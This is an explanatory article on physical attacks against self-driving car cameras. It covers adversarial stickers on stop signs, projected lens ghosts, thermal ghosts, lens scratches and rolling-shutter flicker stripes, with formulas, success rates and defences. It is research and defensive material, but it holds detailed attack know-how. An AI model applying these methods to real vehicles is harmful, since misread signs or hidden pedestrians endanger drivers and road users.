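# Attacks on camera perception in self-driving cars: injected images, generated patterns and shadows

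## How does a car see through a camera, and what can an attacker change?

Attacks on camera perception deliberately change the scene in front of a car, or the light entering its camera, so that the car's software misreads the road. Self-driving cars, and many cars that only assist a driver, use cameras to find traffic signs, lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians. Most of this detection is done by neural networks, and researchers have known since 2013 that small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make such a network give a wrong answer. Around 2017 they began to ask whether the same could happen on a road. The question also concerns ordinary cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States offered traffic sign recognition, which finds and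 reads road signs in camera images.

The consequences of a misreading depend on who is driving. The engineering society SAE defines levels of automation from 0 to 5, which are summarized in *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on driving software. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, and at Level 2 it does both, but the driver must always watch the road. Tesla's Autopilot and Cadillac's Super Cruise are Level 2 systems. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. Level 4 vehicles, such as robotaxis, need no driver under limited conditions, and a Level 5 vehicle would need none anywhere. If a driver-assistance system misses a stop sign, the person at the wheel can still notice it, but a driverless car can rely only on its other sensors and its maps.

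### From the lens to the brakes

When a car approaches a stop sign, light bounces off the sign and passes through one or more lenses onto an image sensor, a grid of up to several million light-sensitive elements. These elements measure brightness but not colour, so manufacturers lay a mosaic of colour filters over them. Automotive sensors often replace some of the usual red, green and blue filters with clear ones, according to *SoK*, a survey of the camera's whole processing chain (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024). Most sensors of the common CMOS type read out the picture row by row, a design known as a rolling shutter.

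Road scenes can contain deep shade and a low sun at the same time. Many automotive sensors therefore take several exposures and merge them into one picture that keeps detail in both dark and bright areas. The merging assumes that the light stays constant from one exposure to the next. Flashing light breaks that assumption and can degrade the merged picture, according to *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026).

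An image signal processor then fills in the missing colours from neighbouring elements, removes noise, adjusts the tones, and scales or crops the result. Other software uses the finished picture to set the exposure for the next ones, so a bright light aimed at the camera can affect later frames as well as the one it hits. These steps also change how a printed pattern appears in the image before it reaches a neural network, which is one reason a pattern that works as an image file may fail on paper.

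The picture goes to an object detector, a network that draws boxes around objects and assigns each a category. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, do both in a single fast pass. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions and then classify them, which takes more computation but is usually more accurate. Some sign-recognition systems add a separate classifier, which takes a cropped picture of a sign and outputs a probability for each type of sign.

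How many pixels the detector gets depends on distance. In the pinhole model, the simplest description of a camera, an object of real size L at distance D has the image size

s = f · L / D

where f is the focal length. Halving the distance doubles the size. From this formula Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, worked out what a camera records on a steady approach: the number of frames in which the sign has size s falls with the square of s. In most of the frames, then, the sign is small and far away.

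A tracker links detections from frame to frame so that a single false or missing box does not make the car react suddenly. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, starts a track once the detector has found an object in 4 consecutive frames and deletes it after 6 consecutive frames without a detection. Autoware, another open-source system, uses 3 and 5 frames. At 30 mph and 20 frames a second, the car covers about 0.7 metres per frame, so an attacker who wants Apollo to stop tracking a sign must hide it continuously for about 4 metres.

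Finally, a planner chooses where to stop and a controller applies the brakes. In the model that Wang and colleagues used, stopping from 30 mph takes about 15 metres, so the car can stop at the sign only if it is already tracking it by the time it is that close.

Some systems instead use a single end-to-end network, which takes in camera images and outputs a steering angle or a path. It doesn't output a box labelled "stop sign" that an attacker could remove, so the attacker tries to make it steer off course. Shen and colleagues reported in 2022 that industry relied mostly on separate modules and built end-to-end networks only for demonstration. That is now a less safe assumption, and *AD²* (2026) deals entirely with attacks on end-to-end systems. But much of the research still assumes separate modules. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traced how sensor errors spread from module to module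 and excluded end-to-end driving as an unusual architecture.

Other networks place objects in three dimensions, often on a map that shows the road from above (a "bird's-eye view"). A flat image doesn't measure depth directly, so a camera-only network has to infer it. *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* (Chi, Msahli and colleagues) explains that many manufacturers therefore add lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. An object's position matters to the attacker as well as its category, because a phantom car 5 metres ahead calls for hard braking, while one 80 metres ahead may call for no response. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes posters on the road surface that made 3D detectors report obstacles exactly where the posters lay.

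### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a trained model gives a wrong output. Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one, and P(c | x′) the probability that the model assigns to a wrong class c, for instance "speed limit 45". In the form that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, give as standard, the attacker looks for the x′ that solves

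maximise log P(c | x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ < ε

The double bars stand for the size of the difference between the two images, and ε limits that size so that a person still recognises a stop sign. An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute how each pixel affects the probability of c and improve x′ in small steps.

The cap is less useful outdoors because a camera cannot register a very faint change. Physical attacks therefore use visible changes and rely on people mistaking them for graffiti, dirt or shade.

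Attacks differ in the error they are meant to cause. A creation attack, which some papers call an "appearing attack", makes the system perceive an object that is not there. An alteration attack makes it mistake a real object for another kind, and a hiding attack makes it miss a real object.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's inner parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most observe its outputs. Carmakers keep their models secret, so attacks on cars on sale are normally black-box. Attackers usually get around this through transfer, which means building a pattern against a model that anyone can download and hoping that it also works on the one in the car. Researchers have mostly studied the easier, white-box case. The attacker had full knowledge of the system in two thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed, and no access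 to its internals in only 9.3%.

Early adversarial images were fragile. A slight rotation or a change of light could undo them, and some researchers concluded that physical attacks posed no threat, as *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) recounts. Athalye and colleagues answered with expectation over transformation: optimising a pattern for its average effect over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions. Let t be one such transformation, drawn at random from a chosen range T. The attacker now solves

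maximise E[log P(c | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here E is the average over all t in T, d measures how different the two transformed images look, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts against the pattern. Leaving the second term aside, compare two patterns at two distances:

- Pattern A reaches a probability of 0.99 at 10 metres and 0.01 at 20 metres, an average log-probability of −2.3.
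- Pattern B reaches 0.60 at both distances, an average of −0.5, and so wins.

Optimising for the 10-metre view alone would have picked A. With this method, Athalye and colleagues made a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints. Making an attack work across a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object. The chosen range also has to match real driving conditions. Wang and colleagues found that earlier attacks on stop signs sampled all image sizes equally often, although a camera on an approaching car records a sign at small sizes far more often than at large ones.

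### The stop-sign stickers of 2018

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier read it as "speed limit 45". They reported the experiment in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2018, and many later studies of traffic signs use it as a comparison. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), averages over conditions in a similar way, but uses photographs of real signs at various distances and angles alongside simulated changes. A mask confines the pattern to patches that resemble graffiti, and a penalty term in the optimisation discourages colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

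In the laboratory, the stickers worked in 100% of the images, which were taken from 15 combinations of distance and angle. The researchers then drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away, at up to 20 mph, with a smartphone filming from the car. They tested every tenth frame, and the classifier gave the wrong speed limit in 84.8% of those frames.

These rates are high, but the target was easy. The attack was white-box, and the researchers had trained the classifier themselves on 17 types of sign. They also cropped the sign out of each frame by hand, so no detector had to find it. When they varied the cropping at random, the share of "speed limit 45" readings fell to 70% on average. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), another group soon showed that these stickers did not fool the best detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues responded with an improved version that fooled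 a YOLO detector.

### Where an attacker can interfere

Kühr and colleagues sorted the attacks in 42 security papers into eight classes. A few require access to the car's wiring or software. An attacker who stays outside the car can interfere in three places.

One thing an attacker can change is the light entering the lens. A projector or laser aimed at the camera can blind it or add something to the picture. Some attacks use ghosts, which are faint secondary images that form when bright light reflects between the elements of a lens, and others flicker the light in step with the rolling shutter. A translucent sticker on the lens has a similar effect, but someone has to get to the car to attach it.

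Objects in the scene are the most common target. An attacker can add stickers, posters, billboards or printed clothing, and some researchers design the patterns with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other, in which one produces images and the other judges whether they look real. A poster needs no power or aiming and is visible to every passing car, but it also stays in place for anyone to find. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) points out that a printed pattern is also hard to update.

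Third, the attacker can change the lighting of the scene by projecting a pattern onto the sign or casting a shadow across it, without touching the sign or the camera. Such an attack can disappear in a moment, but it has to stand out in daylight.

### How close a test comes to driving

Reports of success rest on very different tests. They fall roughly on a scale of six steps:

| Step | What the researchers do | What the test leaves out |
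|---|---|---|
| 1. Edited images | Change image files and feed them to a model | Printing, optics, sensor |
| 2. Filmed printout | Photograph the physical attack with a stationary camera | The changing view from a moving car |
| 3. Moving camera | Film while approaching, then run a model on the video | Tracking, planning, braking |
| 4. Whole car | Run complete driving software on a research vehicle | The undisclosed designs of commercial cars |
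| 5. Car on sale | Drive a production car past the attack and watch how it responds | Often the car's own reaction, since a person is driving |
| 6. Closed-loop drive | Let the system's outputs move the vehicle, which changes what the camera records next | In a simulator, the real camera and road |

The stop-sign stickers were tested up to step 3. The steps don't have to be followed in order, because a simulator can run a closed-loop test without a real camera. Only 25.4% of the works that Shen and colleagues examined tested the whole driving system, whether in simulation or with a real camera, and the share was 7.4% for camera-based object detection.

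The step also affects what a success rate measures. At steps 1 to 3 it is usually a share of images or video frames. From step 4 on it can be a share of drives, which may be only weakly related to the share of frames. Suppose a car passes through m stretches of road where it could detect a sign, and one detection is enough because the car remembers the sign until it has passed it, as some cars on sale do. Let x be the chance that the attack works in any one stretch. A hiding attack has to work in every stretch, so its success rate per drive is xᵐ. A creation attack has to work only once, so its rate is 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. With x = 50% and five stretches, hiding succeeds in 3% of drives and creation in 97%. Wang and colleagues, who derived these formulas in 2024, also describe an attack that always fails in the first half of the approach and always works in the second. Its success rate is 50% per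 frame, but it succeeds in no drives as a hiding attack and in every drive as a creation attack.

The RP2 stickers can make a detector miss a stop sign without making the car run it. In 2023 Wang and colleagues filmed a reproduction of the stickers from 45 metres down to 4, and the detector YOLO v2 missed the sign in 71.2% of cases, averaged over nine distance bands. But when they put the measured rates into a driving simulator, the car never ran the stop sign. Most of the 71.2% came from long distances. Beyond 20 metres the detector did not find a clean stop sign either, and the same average for a clean sign would be 66.4%. In 2024 Wang and colleagues reported the same rates for the bands that both tests covered, but they counted only the last 30 metres, which lowered the average to 56.8%. It fell to 6.6% once they accounted for the car's memory of signs.

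## How can a false image be put into a camera from the roadside?

An attacker who shines light into the lens does not have to touch the sign or the car. Until 2020, researchers who attacked cameras this way from a distance mostly just blinded them, which is easy to notice. In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) used a projector and the reflections inside the lens, called ghosts, to put a small picture into the camera. They tried both creation and alteration attacks on traffic signs.

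### Why a projector cannot simply overlay a sign

Each point in a camera's picture corresponds to one direction in front of the lens. Light from a projector can land on the same pixels as a stop sign only if it arrives from the same direction as the light from the sign. The projector would have to be on the line between the camera and the sign, where it would block the sign. If it is off to one side, the camera records a bright projector next to an unchanged sign.

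Adding lenses can't make the light overlap the sign in the camera's image, as Man and colleagues prove with the standard lens equations. Suppose the attacker places a lens in front of the camera, and the sign and a light source stand side by side at a distance d₁ from that lens. If the lens forms its image at a distance d₃, it magnifies everything at distance d₁ by the same factor, d₃/d₁. The gap between the sign and the light source is also scaled by this factor, so it never closes. The camera's own lens then scales this intermediate image in the same way, so the light still appears beside the sign.

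A pane of glass can combine a real sign and a projected image in the camera's view, because it lets light from the sign through and reflects light from a projector at the side. In a laboratory test, this succeeded in 55% of attempts. But the pane has to stand between the camera and the sign, which is hardly practical on a road.

### How a ghost carries a picture

*Improving Lens Flare Removal with General Purpose Pipeline and Multiple Light* (2023) describes two kinds of lens flare. Scattering flare comes from dust or wear on the front of the lens, and reflective flare comes from reflections inside it. Ghosts are reflective flare. Every glass surface in the lens reflects a little of the light that reaches it, and some of this light hits the sensor in the wrong place. The light can take many paths, so one lamp usually produces several ghosts. Each ghost has the shape of the aperture, the opening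 that limits the light, so a six-sided aperture produces hexagons. Ghosts are normally too weak to see, but the sun or a projector makes them visible.

What makes ghosts useful to an attacker is that they appear somewhere other than their source. Man and colleagues moved a flashlight around in front of a camera and recorded where the light and its ghosts appeared in the picture. Each ghost followed a simple rule:

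G = O − (A − O) / r

Here A is the position of the light source in the picture, O is the centre of the picture, G is the position of the ghost, and r is a constant that differs from ghost to ghost. If r is 3 and the light source appears 600 pixels to the right of the centre, the ghost appears 200 pixels to the left. The projector can therefore stand on one side of the road while its ghost covers a sign on the other. The light source can also be outside the picture, as long as its light enters the lens.

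An ordinary lamp produces a ghost of a single colour. A projector sends different colours in slightly different directions, and several of these beams can contribute to the same ghost, forming a small picture. In one demonstration, the object detector YOLOv3 drew a box around the ghost of a projected stop sign and labelled it a stop sign.

The picture is small because the ghost takes in only a tiny part of the projected light. Let the projector emit a picture of P_O pixels, with height h and width w. Its throwing ratio, r_throw, is the distance to the projected picture divided by the picture's width, so a high ratio means a narrow beam. Let d be the distance to the camera and S_f the area of the patch of light that ends up in the ghost. The number of projector pixels in the ghost is then

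P_f = P_O · S_f / [(h/w) · (d / r_throw)²]

The part in square brackets is the area that the projected picture covers at the camera. The projector in the experiments had 1024 × 768 pixels (786,432 in total) and a throw ratio of 20. The patch measured 0.0156 cm², a little over a millimetre across. At one metre, the projected picture is 5 cm wide and 3.75 cm high, so it covers 18.75 cm². The patch takes up about 1/1,200 of that area, which gives the ghost 654 pixels, or roughly a 26 by 26 grid. At five metres, the picture covers 25 times the area, and the ghost has only 26 pixels, about 5 by 5.

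According to the formula, the side of the grid shrinks in proportion to distance. The grids that Man and colleagues tested shrink faster, with sides that halve with every metre, from 32 by 32 to 2 by 2. They present these sizes as the formula's results, but the formula gives a coarser grid at one metre and a finer one at five. The equipment might therefore be able to do better at long range than it did in the tests.

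### How exposure control darkens the real scene

When a projector shines into the lens, the camera's automatic exposure control shortens the exposure or narrows the aperture, and everything else in the picture gets darker. Man and colleagues measured this with a sheet of white paper and found that the paper kept a fraction γ of its brightness:

γ = I_env / (I + I_env)

I is the light that reaches the camera from the projector and I_env is the ambient light, both in lux, the unit of illuminance. With 400 lux from the projector and 300 lux indoors, γ is 300/700, or 0.43, so the real scene loses more than half its brightness. At noon, with 40,000 lux of daylight, γ for the same projector is 40,000/40,400, or 0.99, so the scene's brightness hardly changes.

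Exposure control darkens the ghost too, but the increase in the projector's light outweighs the dimming. In the model, the ghost's brightness is proportional to γ · I. If the attacker triples the projector's light indoors from 400 to 1,200 lux, γ falls from 0.43 to 0.20, yet the ghost becomes 40% brighter. Exposure control doesn't by itself favour the ghost, since it dims the ghost and the real scene by the same factor. It helps the attacker by keeping the total brightness within the range the sensor can record, because a strong projector could otherwise turn the picture white.

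### An attacker who knows only the camera

Man and colleagues considered two attackers. One can get a camera of the same type as the car's and measure its ghosts, but knows nothing about the classifier. This attacker can only take a picture of the desired sign, shrink it to the number of pixels that fit into the ghost, and project it.

The researchers tried this in a laboratory with a camera made for automated driving. The classifier had the same network design as the one Eykholt and colleagues fooled with stickers, but it could distinguish only eight American signs, with 96% accuracy. The ghost appeared against a blackboard in creation attacks and against a printed sign in alteration attacks. The researchers cut the ghost out of the recorded picture and passed it to the classifier. The success rates below are the share of attempts in which the classifier output the intended sign. For comparison,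 the researchers also added the shrunken pictures directly to image files.

| Distance | Grid by the formula | Grid tested | Creation, image file | Creation, camera | Alteration, image file | Alteration, camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 26 × 26 | 32 × 32 | 98% | 41% | 95% | 33% |
| 2 m | 13 × 13 | 16 × 16 | 98% | 36% | 88% | 33% |
| 3 m | 9 × 9 | 8 × 8 | 80% | 34% | 67% | 34% |
| 4 m | 6 × 6 | 4 × 4 | 36% | 15% | 28% | 10% |
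| 5 m | 5 × 5 | 2 × 2 | 14% | 10% | 13% | 0% |

The success rate of creation attacks fell from 41% at one metre to 10% at five, and that of alteration attacks fell from 33% to 0%. Even these figures overstate how well the attack worked at the longer distances, because a classifier that always gave the same answer would match the intended sign in one case out of eight, or 12.5%. The camera-only attacker was close to that level at four metres and below it at five.

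At four and five metres, the loss occurs because the shrunken signs are too coarse to recognise even as image files. At one and two metres, the signs are detailed enough, and most of the loss comes from changes in colour and brightness between the projector and the finished picture. Altering a real sign is harder than creating a false one because the real sign is still faintly visible under the ghost.

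### Patterns tuned to the classifier

The other attacker has white-box knowledge of the classifier, though the camera remains a black box. Instead of shrinking a picture of a sign, this attacker searches for whatever pattern of coloured blocks will produce the intended answer. The search needs a prediction of what the camera will record. For a single pixel, Man and colleagues use

y = γ · (ρ · I · H · δ/‖δ‖ + x)

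where x is the colour of the real scene, δ the colour sent to the projector and y the colour in the final picture. The constant ρ sets the strength of the ghost, and the matrix H describes how the projector and camera distort colours. The researchers estimated H from 100 pairs of projected and recorded colours. It preserved about 80% of the blue but only half of the red and green, and so the patterns that came out of the search were bluish.

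The search then looks for the pattern Δ that minimises

R(Δ) + c · L, with L = max(−κ, max Z_i − Z_t)

Z_t is the classifier's average score for the intended sign, and max Z_i is the highest average score among all the others. The averages are over random variations in the recorded colours, much as in expectation over transformation. L falls as the intended sign's lead over the others grows, and stops falling once that lead reaches κ. R keeps the pattern weak and penalises negative values especially, because a projector can only add light. c sets the balance between L and R.

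In the laboratory, this greatly improved creation, which succeeded in 100% of attempts at one metre and only slightly fewer at distances up to five metres. Alteration also improved greatly but succeeded less often from three metres on. At low resolution, the most effective patterns are just a few coloured squares, which a person would not take for a sign.

When the researchers simulated alteration with 8-by-8 grids, the overall success rate was 75%. This average doesn't show which signs an attacker can exchange, which is what matters on a road. Most combinations of real and intended sign worked every time, and most of the rest never did. Turning other signs into a school sign was hardest, perhaps because of its unusual colour and shape.

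### Outdoors and with other cameras

For the outdoor test, Man and colleagues put the camera on the bonnet of a vehicle at a junction with a stop sign. The projector stood on the right-hand kerb, about four metres from the camera, and showed patterns tuned to the classifier.

| Time | Ambient light | Alteration, all sign pairs | Stop sign read as yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 40,000 lux | 0% | 0% |
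| Dusk | 4,000 lux | 51% | 100% |
| Night, headlights on | 30 lux | 42.9% | 100% |

The attack also turned the stop sign into an "added lane" or a pedestrian sign in every attempt at dusk and at night. Overall, success rates at dusk and at night were about 30% lower than in the laboratory at the same distance. Man and colleagues attribute this to the less predictable surroundings and to their use of the laboratory model without new measurements.

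Daylight clearly hinders the attack, but the amount of it does not explain the results by itself, since the attack did slightly worse at night than at dusk. The exposure model is also a poor guide to when the attack stops working outdoors. Man and colleagues estimate that for complete success the projector should deliver 4/3 as much light to the camera as the surroundings do, the ratio of 400 to 300 lux in their indoor example. At dusk that would be about 5,300 lux. Their projector reached at most 1,200 lux at one metre, and if its light weakens with the square of the distance, as their model assumes, it delivered about 75 lux at four metres. Half of the attempts at dusk would then have succeeded with projector light equal to 2% of the ambient light.

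A second automotive camera was harder to attack. Its smaller aperture and simpler lens limited the pattern to 16 by 16 at one metre, and the researchers could not switch on its automatic exposure. They reused the model they had fitted to the first camera. Creation succeeded in 75% of attempts at one metre, 46% at two, 34% at three and 12.5% at four. The attack can therefore work on an unfamiliar lens without new measurements, but at four metres it does no better than a constant guess.

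The attack worked in 100% of attempts on a Ring indoor security camera, but the test was much easier. The researchers showed the camera six pictures on a monitor and counted any wrong label as a success. The classifier, trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, had no category for people, so they used items of clothing instead. In simulations with the same classifier, a single patch of colour caused some error in half the cases, and a 3-by-3 pattern did so every time. Getting one particular label out of the 1,000 took a grid of about 15 by 15. An attacker therefore needs far less detail to have a sign misread in some way than to have it read as a particular other sign.

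In another simulation, Man and colleagues attacked a network that sorted small photographs into ten everyday categories. It was protected by defensive distillation, an early training method meant to make networks less sensitive to altered inputs. The attack succeeded more often than it had with traffic signs. The researchers suggest this is because pictures in a category such as "cat" vary much more than pictures of stop signs, which leaves the classifier less certain.

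### Could it work on a passing car?

All these experiments used a camera at a fixed distance, and no vehicle acted on the result. On a moving car, the attacker also has to get the pattern into the lens and keep it in the right place.

The range is short, with five metres the longest distance tested. Man and colleagues say a stronger projector or a longer lens would extend it. They calculate that a powerful projector with a throwing ratio of 100 could work even in full sun, though at a distance of one metre. They also note that dusk, night, cloud and the shade of buildings together make up more than half of the day. They found that lasers can imitate simple objects from farther away, but not complex ones.

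A longer throw makes aiming harder, though. With a ratio of 20, the projected picture is 20 cm wide at four metres. To get the same detail at 20 metres, the attacker needs a ratio of 100, which again makes the picture 20 cm wide, but the projector is now five times as far from a moving target. The ghost requires even more precise aim. Under the resolution model, it contains only what falls on a patch little more than a millimetre across, so a car that sways by a few millimetres would shift the pattern out of the ghost.

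An alteration attack must also keep the ghost on the sign. Man and colleagues say that the overlap has to be nearly complete, and that an attacker who cannot track the camera accurately will succeed only sporadically. As a car drives forward, a roadside projector and a sign farther on both move outward in the picture, but the projector moves faster because it is closer. Suppose the projector is 4 metres ahead, the sign is 20 metres ahead, and the car drives at 30 mph with a camera that takes 20 frames a second. Between one frame and the next, the projector's distance from the picture's centre grows by about 20% and, by the formula for the ghost's position, so does the ghost's. The sign's distance grows by only about 3.5%, so the ghost from a fixed projector would move off the sign within a few frames. Man and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also put the light source on a vehicle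 ahead or on a drone. They did not try tracking themselves, but they cite earlier work that tracked cameras and disabled them with light. A creation attack is easier because the ghost need not cover any particular object, but the beam must still hit the lens.

A bright projector can also leave an obvious burst of light in the picture. Man and colleagues answer that the projector can stay outside the frame, that no human looks at the pictures in a driverless taxi, and that the beam is too narrow for pedestrians to notice. They add that the light only needs to be on briefly, because a few altered frames can cause a wrong action. Whether a few frames are enough depends on the tracker. Apollo requires four consecutive detections, during which a car at 30 mph covers about two metres, half the distance in the outdoor test.

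The results also assume that a detector picks out the right part of the picture. In the experiments with traffic signs, the researchers selected that part themselves. A real detector might ignore a ghost made of a few blue squares, or cut it in half. Man and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee the right crop and suggest designing patterns that fool the detector as well. YOLOv3 did recognise a ghost stop sign, but this was a single example and the picture was fairly detailed.

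Researchers have since tried a similar attack, with movement, on thermal cameras. These record heat instead of visible light, and some developers of automated vehicles use them to find pedestrians in the dark. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed a heat source in the outline of a person in front of such a camera. Its ghost appeared exactly opposite the source, at G = 2O − A, which is the rule from *GhostImage* with r equal to 1. Thermal lenses have round apertures and scatter little heat, so the ghost kept the source's outline. The attacker therefore needed no projector and no knowledge of the detector. Drivers and pedestrians cannot see the heat, so the attack also avoids the problem of glare.

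With a stationary camera two metres from the heat source, three object detectors reported a pedestrian in 100% of the images, both by day and by night. Bhupathiraju and colleagues then drove a small robotic vehicle towards the source, from 2.5 metres away to about one metre, at 2.5 km/h, or about half of walking pace. The success rate fell to 76% for Faster R-CNN, 28% for YOLOv5 and 24% for YOLOv8. They kept the speed low to avoid a collision, because the heat source worked only within one to two metres. They estimate that a source twice as wide might work from 4.5 metres, but acknowledge that it would have to be adjusted as the vehicle moves.

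### Flare without a projector

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes two later attacks that use other forms of flare. DoubleStar (2022) directs two strong lights at a stereo camera, which estimates distance by comparing the pictures from two lenses. The flares differ between the two pictures and lead to a wrong distance. *Adversarial Lens Flares* (2025) works with an ordinary camera. The attacker takes a flare from a ready-made library and optimises its position so that it covers a traffic sign and the classifier misreads the sign. This is a simpler task than the one in *GhostImage*, because the attacker chooses where the flare appears but doesn't draw a picture inside it.

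An attack by He and colleagues works without an attacker at the roadside. Someone makes small scratches on the lens or its protective cover while the car is parked or in for service. The scratches look like normal wear and do nothing until a compact bright light shines on them, such as another car's headlights or the sun's reflection on its bodywork. They then scatter the light into a streak across the picture. Because the light comes from the other car, the streak follows that car from frame to frame, and the attacker doesn't have to aim anything.

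The attack targets networks that estimate distance from a single picture. These networks rely on edges, shading and the point where an object meets the ground, and a streak can disturb all three. He and colleagues simulated streaks on recorded drives and searched for the scratch angles and positions with the greatest average effect over a sequence of frames. The networks then placed vehicles up to 32% too close or 36% too far away. Physically scratched acrylic and glass covers also produced errors well above the normal fluctuation.

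This attack requires access to the particular car, and the attacker cannot adjust anything afterwards. It fails when so many lights are in view that their streaks cover the target and mask the intended streak. He and colleagues did not test cameras behind a windscreen, where the glass is farther from the lens. In their model, increasing the gap between the scratch and the lens opening from 13 to 20 mm shortened the streak by 35%.

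### Hoods, coatings and flare detection

The simplest protection against ghosts is a lens hood, a rim that shades the lens from the side. It blocks light from sources outside the picture, so an attacker would have to place the projector in view, where the burst of light is easier to detect. But a hood can also block part of the camera's field of view. Man and colleagues consider that unacceptable for many automated vehicles, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues consider it unacceptable for thermal cameras. A hood also wouldn't stop the scratch attack, in which the light comes from a car in the middle of the scene.

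Manufacturers can also reduce the reflections inside the lens. Anti-reflection coatings suppress flare only partly, and Man and colleagues knew of no lens that was free of it. They mention liquid lenses, which focus by changing shape and offer fewer paths for reflections, but these were not in wide use. Results from their second camera suggest that even an ordinary lens makes the attack harder if its design is simpler, though that camera differed from the first in other ways too. *Comprehensive stray light (flare) testing* (Knappen, 2023) describes how engineers can measure how prone a camera is to flare by shining a small, bright light into it.

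Software could instead look for suspicious ghosts, though Man and colleagues were cautious about this idea in 2020. Ghosts are transparent and hard to find, harmless ones are common enough to cause false alarms, and an attacker might shape a ghost to deceive the detector. They also doubted that existing methods for making classifiers more robust would help, since those assume small changes to the image and a ghost can be as bright as the attacker likes. In the conference version of the paper, they add that tracking could expose an object that appears suddenly. Checking signs against their known positions on a map would also help with false signs, but not with sudden obstacles. Comparing the camera's images with data from other sensors would make the attack harder, because the attacker would have to deceive those sensors as well.

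Three years later, the same group's *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2023) kept the attack largely the same and added a working detector. The detector only has to check whether a ghost overlaps a detected object, not whether the ghost contains a malicious pattern, and it uses consistency over space and time to remove false alarms. The geometry of ghosts suits such a check because a ghost moves with its light source, along a line through the centre of the picture, while a real sign moves with the road scene.

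On experimental data, the defence's worst equal error rate was 5%. This means that at the setting where its two error rates are equal, it would miss one attack in 20 and raise a false alarm in one harmless case in 20. The sun and headlights routinely cause ghosts in a car's camera, while attacks are presumably very rare, so nearly all alarms at that setting would be false. A car that braked or ignored a sign at every alarm would create a new danger. A stricter setting would reduce the false alarms but let more attacks through.

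Bhupathiraju and colleagues changed a thermal camera's signal processing so that it detects and suppresses false shapes, or ghosts. This removed all the ghosts in their outdoor tests, which used a single camera model and a heat source no more than two and a half metres away.

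## Can pulsed light or radio waves corrupt a picture while the camera records it?

A camera takes many milliseconds to record a picture and pass it on, and an attacker can interfere during that time. Flickering light can put coloured stripes across a sign in the picture or disrupt the merging of several exposures, and radio waves can corrupt the image data on their way from the sensor to the processor. Most of these attacks give the attacker less control over the picture than GhostImage's projected ghosts, but one has worked from much farther away.

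### How flicker becomes stripes

The main camera in Baidu's reference design for Apollo has a rolling shutter, which exposes each row 30 microseconds later than the row above it. Exposing all 1,088 rows therefore takes about 33 milliseconds, nearly the whole interval between frames at 30 frames a second. If the light changes during that time, different rows record different light.

Suppose a lamp next to a stop sign shines red for 2 milliseconds, then green for 2 milliseconds, and repeats this 250 times a second. People see a steady yellowish light, because the eye cannot follow flicker faster than about 50 to 90 cycles a second. In the picture, one cycle of the lamp covers

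1 / (250 per second · 30 microseconds) ≈ 133 rows

If each row is exposed for 1 millisecond, about 33 rows in each cycle receive only red light, about 33 receive only green, and the rows between them record a mixture. A sign 0.75 metres high fills about 150 rows at a distance of 20 metres, so slightly more than one cycle of red and green bands appears on it.

The exposure time determines how distinct the stripes are. Let f(t) be the brightness of one colour of the lamp at time t, as a fraction of its maximum. Row v then records the average

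g(v) = (1/t_exp) · ∫ f(t) dt, from t = v · t_row to t = v · t_row + t_exp

where t_row is the delay between rows and t_exp the exposure time. With an exposure of 4 milliseconds, every row would collect one full cycle of red and green, and the stripes would disappear.

*Invisible Perturbations* (2021) describes an early attack of this kind and its limits. Long exposures weaken it, and it can produce only translucent stripes in a few colours. The stripes also appear at a different height whenever the lamp and the camera are not synchronised.

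### Keeping the stripes on the sign

On a road, the stripes are even harder to control. If the lamp repeats its pattern every 33 milliseconds and the camera starts a new frame every 33.3, the stripes shift by about 11 rows per frame and roll across the sign. As the car approaches, the sign also moves within the picture and grows from about 94 rows at 32 metres to 300 at 10 metres. The classifier's output may then change from one frame to the next, which a car could detect as a fault.

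Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems with a system called GhostStripe, described in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*. Coloured LEDs light the sign and repeat their pattern at exactly the camera's frame rate. A roadside laser rangefinder measures the distance to the approaching car, and the system uses that distance to calculate the sign's size in the picture and stretch the light pattern to match.

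This keeps the stripes steady, but the attacker still doesn't know when each frame begins. The stripes can settle at any height on the sign, so the attacker can't choose which wrong sign the classifier will output. A second version of GhostStripe solves this with a sensor clamped to the camera's power cable, so someone must first get access to the car.

Guo and colleagues tested the system during the day in partly cloudy weather. They drove towards a full-size stop sign at about 10 km/h with the Apollo camera behind the windscreen. The table shows shares of video frames, averaged over the drives unless otherwise noted, for patterns designed with white-box knowledge of the classifier.

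| Method | Any wrong sign | One particular wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker without timing control | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe without access to the car | 81.5% | about 50% |
| With the cable sensor, but not following the car's movement | 48.2% | 35.3% |
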